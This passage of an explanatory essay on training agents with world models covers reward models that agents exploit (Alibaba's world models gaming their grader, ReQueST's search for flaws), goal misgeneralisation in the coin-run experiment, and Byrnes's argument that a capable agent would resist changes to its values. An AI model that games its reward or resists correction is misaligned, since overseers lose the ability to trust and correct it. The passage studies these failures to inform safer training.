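Alibaba's world models exploited their grader in a similar way. One remedy is to stop training early or penalise distance from the starting policy, which keeps d small. Partly for this reason, Dreamer 4's pull towards recorded behaviour may help with reward errors as well as prediction errors. Another remedy is to keep collecting human judgements of the current policy's behaviour.

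ReQueST searches its learned reward model for exploitable flaws before the agent acts. In the navigation task, the methods that used only real visits learned a reward model that wrongly gave high scores to positions beyond the goal. ReQueST generated high-scoring rollouts of this kind, received the correct labels for them, and ended with very few false positives. Both ReQueST and the frozen rating network in Byrnes's example end with a fixed function learned from people's judgements, but ReQueST's main advantage is that it searches this function for errors first.

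The agent in the apple experiment chose the best of 128 random plans at a time, which tests the reward model only lightly. A policy trained by gradients over millions of imagined steps would search much harder and might find flaws that this agent missed. The results therefore show that 700 judged clips were enough for a weak planner, but not how many a strong policy would need.

### Goals that fit the training and fail elsewhere

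An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward in training was correct. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from ordinary failure in a new situation because the agent remains competent. In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level in a platform game. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

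Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* how this can happen in an agent with a world model. The agent chooses plans using its value function's predictions, and the reward only corrects that function afterwards. If a plan's predicted value was 10 but the reward was −5, training lowers the value of whatever features seemed responsible. This correction is a rule of thumb that doesn't identify the true cause. Once the value function predicts the rewards correctly, there is no error left to change what it has learned to value.

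In the coin game, for example, suppose the value function is w₁ × coin + w₂ × wall, and the end wall is three times as prominent on the screen, so that coin = 1 and wall = 3 when both are in view. The reward is 10, and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to its feature, so w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁. Training stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, where the prediction is 1 + 9 = 10, equal to the reward. If the coin and the wall are then put in different places, the value function assigns 1 to the coin and 9 to the wall, so the agent runs to the wall.

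Perfectly predicting where each path leads would not help this agent, because it already knows how to reach both the coin and the wall. More imagined practice might not help either, because a world model trained on the original levels would probably keep putting the coin beside the wall. But if training includes levels where the agent gets 10 points for a coin with no wall in view, the only weights that fit all the rewards are w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.

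A person or an automatic search has to find the levels that separate the two goals. ReQueST's search for disagreement is one such method for a reward model. Networks with different starting values may divide the credit differently between the coin and the wall, and would then predict different rewards for a coin on its own. As in the trolley problem, one label on an unusual situation is more informative than thousands on ordinary ones, provided that the world model can generate that situation.

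LeCun's design would reduce the problem for the period a plan covers, but not beyond it. The agent can apply its fixed costs directly to the situations it imagines, so it needs the critic only to estimate costs after the plan ends. Those later costs can still be most of the total, as later rewards are in Dreamer.

Byrnes also concludes that an agent trained on rewards need not want the reward itself. A child who has learned to like sweets, and later learns that sweets cause certain signals in the brain, doesn't automatically start to want the signals. An agent might therefore never try to seize control of its reward. But it would judge any future correction by its present values, and Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to resist having those values changed unless it has learned to welcome correction. This prediction is based on the structure of such agents, not on experiments.

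Byrnes's own suggestion combines parts of both proposals. The agent would learn several separate assessments of each plan, such as how much food it will lead to, and combine them using a short formula that people can read. Hunger seems to work this way in animals, since the same prediction of food makes a plan attractive before a meal and unattractive after one. Supervisors could immediately change an agent's priorities by changing the formula, much as LeCun's configurator changes the weights on his costs. Byrnes has no specific plan for choosing or training the assessments, and each could generalise wrongly in the same way as the value placed on the wall.
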